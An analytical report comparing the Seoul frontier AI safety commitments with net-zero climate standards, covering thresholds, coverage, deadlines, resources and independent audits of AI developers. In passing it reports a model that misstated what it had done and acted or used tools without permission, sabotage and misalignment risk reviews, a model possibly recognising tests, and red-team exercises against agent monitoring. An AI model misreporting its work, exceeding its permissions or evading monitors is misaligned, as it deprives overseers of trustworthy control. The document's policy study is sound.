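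Even with a single wording, two competent assessors could read a threshold correctly and disagree about whether a model meets it. In a hypothetical trial, 10 out of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for weapons work using the internet alone, and 20 out of 100 complete it with a model's help. One assessor might call the help "significant" (Anthropic's word) or "meaningful" (OpenAI's and Microsoft's) because the success rate doubled. Another might disagree because 80 people still failed with the model's help, at a task easier than real weapons work.

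Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy updates that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

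Numerical thresholds would help the assessors agree, because two people who run the same benchmark in the same way should get nearly the same result. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. However, assessors may learn little about a real attack from these scores, given Karnofsky's doubts about written tests.

A rule for inconclusive tests might help assessors agree more than more precise wording of the threshold would. Two assessors can more easily agree that a dangerous capability can't be ruled out than that a model definitely has it. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out such capabilities. The Seoul text doesn't specify whether a company should treat a model as dangerous when tests are inconclusive.

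### Coverage from training to modified copies

Climate rules cover emissions along the value chain. The equivalent for AI is to cover a model from training to the copies that other people modify. The Seoul commitments make no exception for particular countries, and under paragraph I signatories assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", but the text is firmer about some stages than others.

Release is the best-covered stage, since the duty to assess a model during training applies only "as appropriate". The gap is smaller in the frameworks, where METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 and for halting development in eight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. At "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before release. At "Critical", it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026,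 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It said the company is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation.

The Seoul text does not define "deploy", so it is unclear whether giving a model to a company's own researchers counts. Internal models are often the most capable in existence, and staff may use them for months before anyone outside sees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is a model evading human oversight. OpenAI does more than this in practice. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists an alignment evaluation,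 which tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block internal use. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers internal models if their risks from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or from automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. These include, at a minimum, any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses this higher risk.

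The largest gap in coverage is open weights. The Seoul text covers the protection of unreleased weights but not their publication, though Meta and Mistral AI have published the weights of many models. Once weights are published, anyone can download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. An oil company that counts scope 3 emissions has to include those from the fuel its customers burn. On the same principle, an AI company would test an open model with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. Signatories could read "foreseeable use and misuse" in Paragraph I as covering such changes, but nothing in the text obliges them to.

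The commitments also stop covering a model once newer ones overtake it, even though altered copies of it can still exist. A climate target, by contrast, would still cover an old coal plant after a bigger one opened.

Coverage also depends on which dangers a company looks for. The UN expert group wants targets to include every greenhouse gas, with separate targets for gases such as methane where those gases matter. The Seoul text refers to "severe risks" without listing any. According to METR, G42 and Meta each covered two areas, cyberattacks and biological threats, with Meta also including chemical threats in the second. Google DeepMind covered five, including harmful manipulation and misalignment. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but a problem outside those categories soon appeared in one of its models.

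### Thresholds and decisions in 2026

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 7 August 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

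This is good evidence that a published threshold can change what a company does before release. It is less clear how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links a two-week pause in some frontier training to that incident and says that a large training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

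OpenAI then released the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. A limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber capabilities. Paragraph IV allows such a release if the company assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The threshold therefore delayed the model and narrowed access to it, but OpenAI's own leaders make that assessment, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee.

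OpenAI's decision later that month looks stronger. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, gave the reasons. The model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

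Neither fault falls within the three areas for which OpenAI had set capability thresholds. The episode shows that the company will give up a commercially valuable release over safety, which sceptics of voluntary pledges might not have predicted. It is weaker evidence for the Seoul method, in which a company sets a threshold in advance and then keeps to it. An outsider could confirm that OpenAI withheld the model, but would need the test results and the pass mark to judge whether OpenAI was right to release the next one.

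Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on a forecast and can be met in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. Double the rate means two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

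In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expectations makes the threshold more cautious, because the company has to act before the acceleration is clear in the data. It also makes the finding harder to check, since two assessors with the same data may forecast differently.

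Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on it that leaves out important information. The declaration does not automatically require a halt. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. Elsewhere it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments makes no exception for what competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the end of the company's earlier, firmer pledge to pause.

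### Verdicts on thresholds and coverage

The Seoul text partly meets the criterion of measurable targets. Signatories "will" set thresholds and assess models against them, and under the definitions such an assessment should be possible. But a company could set a threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it and still comply with the letter of paragraph II. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly closes this loophole by calling for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Seoul text also partly meets the coverage criterion. It includes the whole lifecycle in principle, but it is vague about training and internal use and does not mention published weights.

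Signatories' practices vary more than the text of the commitments. Nine of the 20 signatories had capability thresholds when METR counted in December 2025, so most lacked the thresholds this comparison starts from, although the Seoul text allows other kinds. OpenAI and Anthropic partly meet both criteria. They extend some safeguards to training or internal use, and OpenAI has slowed a model because of a threshold it had published in advance. Neither has a biological threshold that two independent assessors would reliably apply in the same way, which is the minimum the climate rule requires.

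## Dated steps, plans and resources

A company that promises net zero by 2050 can do nothing for twenty years without breaking its word. By the time it misses the target, the executives who made the promise will probably have left. Climate standards set early deadlines so that outsiders find out within a few years whether the company has started. They also call for the company to explain how it will pay for the work, because a lack of effort can show up in budgets and hiring before it shows up in emissions.

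### The climate timetable

Under recommendation 2 of the UN High-Level Expert Group, a company sets its first targets within a year of making its pledge. Each short-term target covers five years or less. The group wanted the first targets to be due in 2025, and recommendation 1 adds targets for 2030 and 2035. This five-year cycle matches the Paris Agreement, under which countries raise their commitments at least every five years. Companies' progress in one round can therefore support stronger national pledges in the next. The company also reports its progress every year and explains any change of plan.

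The draft ISO standard allows longer gaps between targets. According to Net Zero Climate's *Guidance on understanding ISO/DIS 14060 and how to contribute to the process* (2026), the first interim target must fall no more than five years after the company sets it, but later ones can be up to ten years apart. Suppose a company sets its targets in 2027 and aims for net zero in 2050. It needs at least four interim targets under the UN rule, for example in 2032, 2037, 2042 and 2047, but only two under the ISO draft, in 2032 and 2042. Under the ISO schedule, if the company falls behind in 2033, it may not miss a formal target until 2042.

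The draft net zero standard (ISO, 2026) requires a company's top management to review the company's plan at least once a year and to arrange remedial action if progress has been inadequate. The company must also publish its transition plan within two years of setting a target (ESG Today, *ISO Releases Draft Net Zero Standard*).

### Money, staff and pay

Recommendation 4 covers the transition plan. The plan lists the actions that will meet each target, with dated indicators of progress. It also shows how capital spending, research and staff training fit the targets, who in the company is responsible, and how executives' pay depends on meeting the targets.

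Spending matters because it gives early warning. If a power company promises to halve its emissions in five years but spends $800 million of its $1 billion annual investment on extending the life of its coal plants, an investor can see in the first year that the company has not funded its promise. This might not be clear from the emissions data for another three years. The group therefore asks companies to report their planned investment in new and old assets separately.

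The group does not say how much a company should spend. The ISO draft is vaguer still. It requires top management to provide "adequate resources" but only to consider linking incentives to the targets, so a board could reject the link after considering it and still conform.

The group also accepts that nobody can predict the path to 2050. It values plans that are updated often because they disclose a company's assumptions and uncertainties. This answers part of the case for loose AI pledges, because a developer that cannot foresee what its models will do in two years can still publish what it expects, how many people it has assigned to the problem and what would change its mind.

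### The Seoul deadline and the promise to invest

The only deadline in the Seoul text was 10 February 2025, for publishing a safety framework. The original signatories had less than nine months to meet it, which is within the UN group's one-year limit for first targets, and the four companies that joined on 7 February had three days.

The text in AGORA sets no dates after that. It has no deadline for a second version of the framework or for companies to have their safeguards working, and it does not require an annual report. Signatories promise to explain changes of approach in public updates, but a company that changes nothing does not have to publish anything.

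Paragraph V commits companies to "continually invest" in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and apply mitigations, including processes for checking whether the mitigations are still adequate. "Continually" specifies how long the investment must last but not how large it must be, so a company that always employed one safety researcher could claim to comply. Paragraph VI commits companies to provide "sufficient resources" for carrying out the rest. That wording is no looser than ISO's "adequate resources", but a company following the climate rules also publishes its spending plans and reviews its progress every year, which gives outsiders some basis for disputing its idea of "adequate".

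Fixed dates don't suit some steps, because a safeguard due on a set date could come after the dangerous capability it is meant for. Several frameworks tie such steps to events instead. Magic committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. Naver's framework combines the two approaches, with a goal of evaluating systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. METR found some commitment on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the 12 frameworks it compared in December 2025.

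Other steps depend only on the company's own decisions. It can hire staff, publish a report or commission an audit by a given date, however capable its models turn out to be. The Seoul signatories could have set dates for all of these.

### What happened in February 2025

The deadline seems to have prompted most of the companies that were willing to act. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced one, over half of them in 2025. If these are the same 12, more than half of the frameworks appeared in the first three months of the year, before and after the deadline.

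Then the count stopped. It was still 12 in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the names, which divide as follows once the original signatories are separated from the later ones:

| | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
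| Joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | 01.ai, MiniMax |

Of the eight companies in the right-hand column, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published such a framework. It points out that the problem was not specific to China, since the other five companies were from elsewhere.

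Some of the eight companies may have thought they had no frontier model to write about, since the Seoul definition compares a model with the best of its day. However, the preamble does not exempt such companies, and they could have explained in a paragraph that they had no frontier model.

xAI met the date with a draft. The draft promised a revised version within three months, and the company missed that second deadline, which it had set itself. It published the final version in August 2025.

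Within days of the deadline, The Midas Project gave the 16 original signatories letter grades for the quality of each written policy and, where its staff had evidence, for how the company had carried it out. According to the announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, and six received an F. The announcement does not list those six, but METR's list also has six original signatories without a framework. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade. Meta and xAI had published something but still fell short. The group found the risk thresholds vague in every policy, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

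These grades are one watchdog's judgement, but a later study with a more explicit method was no more favourable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. More importantly, they found that the commitments were often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them, which means a company can publish a plan on time that nobody can check.

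Newer grades cover general safety practice rather than the Seoul promise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral AI came last.

Resources may explain part of the pattern. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the earlier White House pledges, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also have a Seoul framework. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice, and this shared guidance may have helped them. But they are also among the richest and most closely watched signatories, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

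Even a rich company may limit what it will spend. In its framework, Meta promised to secure its models against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The company can therefore reject a safeguard as too expensive without breaking its own policy.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to find out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its leaders were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years.

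Computing power is to an AI developer what capital spending is to a power company, and researchers cannot test ideas on large models without it. The promise specified an amount, a purpose and an end date, which made it far more definite than "sufficient resources", but it still allowed very different outcomes.

Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise. It must give its safety team 20 units, or five a year if it spreads them evenly over the four years. If the company uses 50 units in the first year and 400 in the fourth, the team's share falls from 10% to just over 1%, less than a reader who remembered only "20%" would expect. The company would still have kept its promise, as it would if it held back all 20 units until the last year.

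Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. The company had never clearly explained to staff how it would calculate the share. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, which promise "sufficient resources", within days of Leike's public complaint.

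In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the promise as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This broadened the promise from work on controlling future superhuman systems to "safety efforts", which could include filtering harmful requests to today's chatbot. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let an outsider check either version.

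Most of the evidence about the shortfall comes from former staff and unnamed sources, so its exact size is unknown. But if the company had kept its promise, it could easily have shown this by publishing a single percentage. Developers have commercial reasons to hide their total computing power, and paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments lets them withhold sensitive information. Those reasons are weaker for a share, because a rival who learns that 15% of computing power went to safety research still does not know the total.

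The climate rules would have exposed most of the problems. Under the ISO draft, a company measures its progress against a documented base year, so readers know what a percentage refers to. Yearly figures would have shown a shortfall by the summer of 2024, when the four-year promise still had three years to run. An AI version of such a rule would also need to define safety work, because companies can relabel research more easily than carbon dioxide emissions.

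### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The administration called it "morally binding", which creates no legal duty, but the accord left room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

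The accord has four commitments, which its drafters present as layers of protection around frontier models:

1. Technical controls on the models. These include protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
2. Internal monitoring of whether the models are safe.
3. Audits by an outside party.
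4. Oversight by the company's board.

None of the terms had a date. Basu (2026) summed up part of them as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Straits Times reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The White House published the dates in a statement on X on the evening of 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps, which the table below sorts by commitment.

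| Commitment | Step and deadline | What has no date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Controls that go beyond the minimum standards |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team by 31 December 2026 | The team's first findings |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | The end of the first audit |
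| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | Any later meeting |

The accord's steps improve on the Seoul text. Paragraph VI of that text commits a company to assigning roles and responsibilities without naming any, whereas the accord specifies a monitoring team and a board committee. Seoul signatories use external evaluations only "as appropriate", but every signatory of the accord has promised to hire an outside auditor, though how independent that auditor will be is a separate matter. Outsiders can also check most of the steps, such as whether each company has announced a roadmap by New Year's Day.

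However, nearly all the steps only require companies to start work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report in 2027 and still have met every deadline. The board meeting is a weaker commitment than the rest because companies only "aim" to hold it. The schedule sets no amounts for staff or money, so a monitoring team could consist of two people. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no penalty for missing a date.

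The roadmaps could fill some of these gaps, since each company has to announce its own timeline for technical controls. If the timelines cover several years and include named steps and a budget, they will be closer to a net-zero transition plan than anything the Seoul text requires. If they state only general intentions, there will be no further dates after 31 January 2027.

AI companies may need to revise their plans more often than the climate rules require. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Under a five-year cycle, the first AI plans would not be due for revision until 2028 or later, long after the models they describe had gone out of use. A yearly report is a more reasonable minimum for AI, and Anthropic already promises risk reports more often than that, every three to six months.

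### Verdicts on timing and resources

The Seoul text partly meets the criterion of dated steps, because it set one definite, early deadline but no later ones. It also partly meets the criterion of a published plan with resources behind it. Signatories have to publish a framework and commit "sufficient resources", but they don't have to disclose spending or staff numbers. The text doesn't mention executive pay, so it doesn't meet that part of the UN rule.

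By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, including ten of the original 16. The best of them now report more often than the UN group asks. Practice on resources is much weaker. METR identified nine elements that recur across the frameworks, and none is a budget, a staffing level or a link to pay. OpenAI made the most definite promise of resources of any signatory, its 20% pledge, but appears not to have fulfilled it in its original form. Six companies have new dates to meet under the White House accord, the first on 31 December 2026.

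## Independent checking

A company that publishes targets, plans and progress reports gives outsiders something to read, but they still have to decide whether to believe it. An outside checker could look into any of four things:

- The plan's assumptions. Would the plan work if the company carried it out? A power company may be counting on a technology that nobody sells yet, and an AI company may be counting on its tests to catch a dangerous capability before release.
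- The reported facts. Did the company emit what it says it emitted, or run the tests it describes and get those results?
- The model's measured risk. How likely is the model to help someone build a weapon, or to act against the people using it?
- Adherence. Did the company follow its own framework, for instance by holding back a model that had crossed a threshold?

Readers can judge a climate pledge mostly from an accurate emissions figure, because the harm depends on the tonnes emitted. An AI company can report accurate facts and still misjudge the risk. It may truthfully report that its model failed a written virology test, although a patient attacker could get much more out of the model than the test did. It may also follow its safety framework fully and still release a dangerous model, if the framework is weak.

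### The climate rules

Recommendation 8 of the UN High-Level Expert Group calls for annual disclosure and third-party verification. Companies must report in a standard open format on public platforms. Large businesses should also seek an outside evaluation of their annual progress report that is close to an audit of adherence, with an opinion on how they govern their climate work and a check of their internal controls.

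The common format matters as much as the auditor. Suppose one company reports a 20% cut in emissions since 2019, including its suppliers' emissions, and another reports a 30% cut since 2022, excluding suppliers. Even if auditors confirmed both figures, a reader couldn't tell which company had done more.

In 2022 there was no international system for verifying net-zero pledges, and developing countries were short of people who could do the work. The group therefore allowed for a gradual start, in which alliances of pledgers first encourage independent evaluation and then set a timeline for making it mandatory. Alliances should also take complaints from the public and avoid conflicts of interest that would stop them from holding members to account.

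Draft ISO 14060 requires both validation and verification of every claim, so checkers must examine the plan's assumptions as well as the reported facts. The company chooses who does the checking. It can use its own staff (a "first party"), someone with a stake such as a customer (a "second party"), or an independent outsider (a "third party"). ISO's neutrality principle bars its standards from requiring any of these. ISO acknowledges in its consultation guide that people are more likely to believe a claim if an accredited third party has checked it. Accreditation means a national body has examined the checker's competence and impartiality. But governments can cite the standard in their own rules and add a requirement for outside checking.

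The choice of checker can change the result. A company might report a 30% cut but leave out a factory it recently bought. A colleague of the people who compiled the figure would probably catch an arithmetic error, but might hesitate to mention the factory if their manager's bonus depended on the total. Under the ISO draft, a company that relied on this colleague's check could make the same claim as a rival that hired an accredited auditor. A reader would have to find out who had checked each claim, which is unnecessary under the UN rule.

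Even honest staff miss problems. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led the company to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but its public account of its safeguards was wrong for most of a year, and nobody outside the company could correct it.

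### What the Seoul text asks for

The Seoul commitments are firmest about outside testing of models. In the preamble, as AGORA reproduces it, signatories affirm their commitment to "internal and external red-teaming" for severe threats. Paragraph I is weaker because companies "should consider" the results of evaluations by independent parties or governments "as appropriate", and they could do so without ever commissioning an evaluation. Neither passage specifies how much access outside evaluators get or whether they may publish their findings.

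Paragraph VII commits companies to public transparency, but each company decides what to withhold by weighing its secrets against the benefit to society, and no one reviews its decision. The paragraph also sets no format or frequency for disclosure, so two signatories could both comply by publishing documents that nobody can compare.

Paragraph VIII lists three of the four things a checker could examine: the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. So the drafters had evidently thought about outside checks. Yet an AI company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so, whereas a company with a net-zero pledge would fail the UN rule if it said that no outsider had examined its emissions.

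### What outsiders can learn from public documents

Wang and colleagues made the largest outside attempt to check AI pledges when they scored 16 companies on the earlier White House commitments. Ten of those companies also signed at Seoul. The researchers applied 30 indicators to each company, making 480 decisions in total. For each decision, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, with the help of an AI search tool, and read what they found. They ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score through what it chose to publish.

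OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, including the Seoul signatories Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and Nvidia.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The search leaves out undisclosed work, and it may have missed published documents, which companies often bury several layers deep on their websites or take down.

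Points are also uncertain evidence, because the researchers could not check whether a company's description of its own conduct was true. Each indicator was yes or no, so a small programme could earn the same point as a large one. The scores are good evidence about disclosure, the subject of the UN group's first demand, but they are not verification in ISO's sense, which requires someone with access to the company's records.

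### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has come closer to that role than anyone else, but in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it wrote that nobody should regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It did its early work on those models under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and too little access for a proper evaluation.

METR later began to review the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version would omit.

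In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people and organisations using it. METR read the unredacted version and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It was less convinced by some of the arguments, because the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it and the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

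The next review is the most useful for seeing how the different kinds of check can diverge. Anthropic had argued that the same model posed very little risk of automating dangerous research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, reached three separate findings:

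- One reported fact was wrong. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a different answer, and although Anthropic followed up with all five, one never answered the question directly. The correct statement was that 15 of the 16 thought it unlikely.
- The reasoning was weak. The lowest answer on offer was a chance of "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box. Anthropic had also assumed that a model has to automate research fully before it becomes dangerous. METR pointed out that a model could speed up AI progress enormously while people still chose the direction.
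- The conclusion was nevertheless right. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

Anyone who heard only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have missed two of these. METR had seen internal monitoring results, the survey questions and, from its earlier review, five passages that the public never saw. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It did not do so and redacted nothing, but readers had to trust that it would also have let a harsher review be published.

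*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a short review of another part of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. Its only source was the internal version of that report. Anthropic kept the same veto over the review and again made no redactions.

The terms then changed when Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish without a company veto.

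### The November findings and the redactions

METR used its deeper access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

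According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The remaining public evidence is mainly an index of benchmark results. In METR's preferred analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is double the earlier pace, so a reader could use the published numbers to argue that the company was well short of it or far beyond it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that the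 hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the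 indicators in the private report.

The public sentence was arguably true, but it left out how close the company thought it was to a threshold that triggers new duties under its own framework. Even a careful reader could not have found this out. The case is better evidence for the value of third-party checks than a fabricated figure would be, because it shows what a checker can add even when a company is mostly candid.

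Anthropic's position changed soon afterwards. Early in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public one that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have contributed, though the company gave other reasons.

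### Has anyone audited adherence?

All these reviews deal with Anthropic's claims about risk. No signatory appears to have published an independent audit of whether it followed its whole safety framework. The November review comes closest, because crossing a threshold triggers many of a framework's duties.

Other published work provides some independent checking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR looked at all four companies in the same month, which is the closest equivalent in AI to the UN group's comparable data. METR said the companies had withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

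Testers have also attacked companies' safeguards to see whether they work. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 against Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and another at OpenAI in October that METR ran with a member of the research group Redwood Research. Both revealed new vulnerabilities. In 2025, METR advised OpenAI on the experiments it ran under its Preparedness Framework before releasing open-weight models, and published OpenAI's response.

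Full audits are lacking partly because companies rarely write frameworks an auditor could use. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found would hamper even an auditor with inside access. An auditor can verify that a company ran a test before release, but not that it provided "sufficient resources" unless someone has defined "sufficient".

Anthropic is planning a broader check. In September 2026 it hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says they will be able to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". They will observe models during training and speak directly to employees. Many details are undecided, and there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

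### Four objections

Few people can do this work. METR spent about 28 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks) on one question at one company. Doing the same at all 20 signatories would take about eleven people a year, and there is more than one question to check at each company. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than skill, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

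But much of the checking needs no rare expertise. An ordinary auditor could have noticed that a survey had 15 clear answers, not 16, and could check whether a safety committee met. Companies could start by having such facts checked now and leave the scarce specialists to judge the models' risks. This would follow the UN group's idea of phasing in independent evaluation while the supply of checkers grows.

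Funding raises a different problem when it comes from the company under review. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture also earns its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI. A checker that is an important customer of the developer counts as a second party in ISO's terms, however conscientious its staff are.

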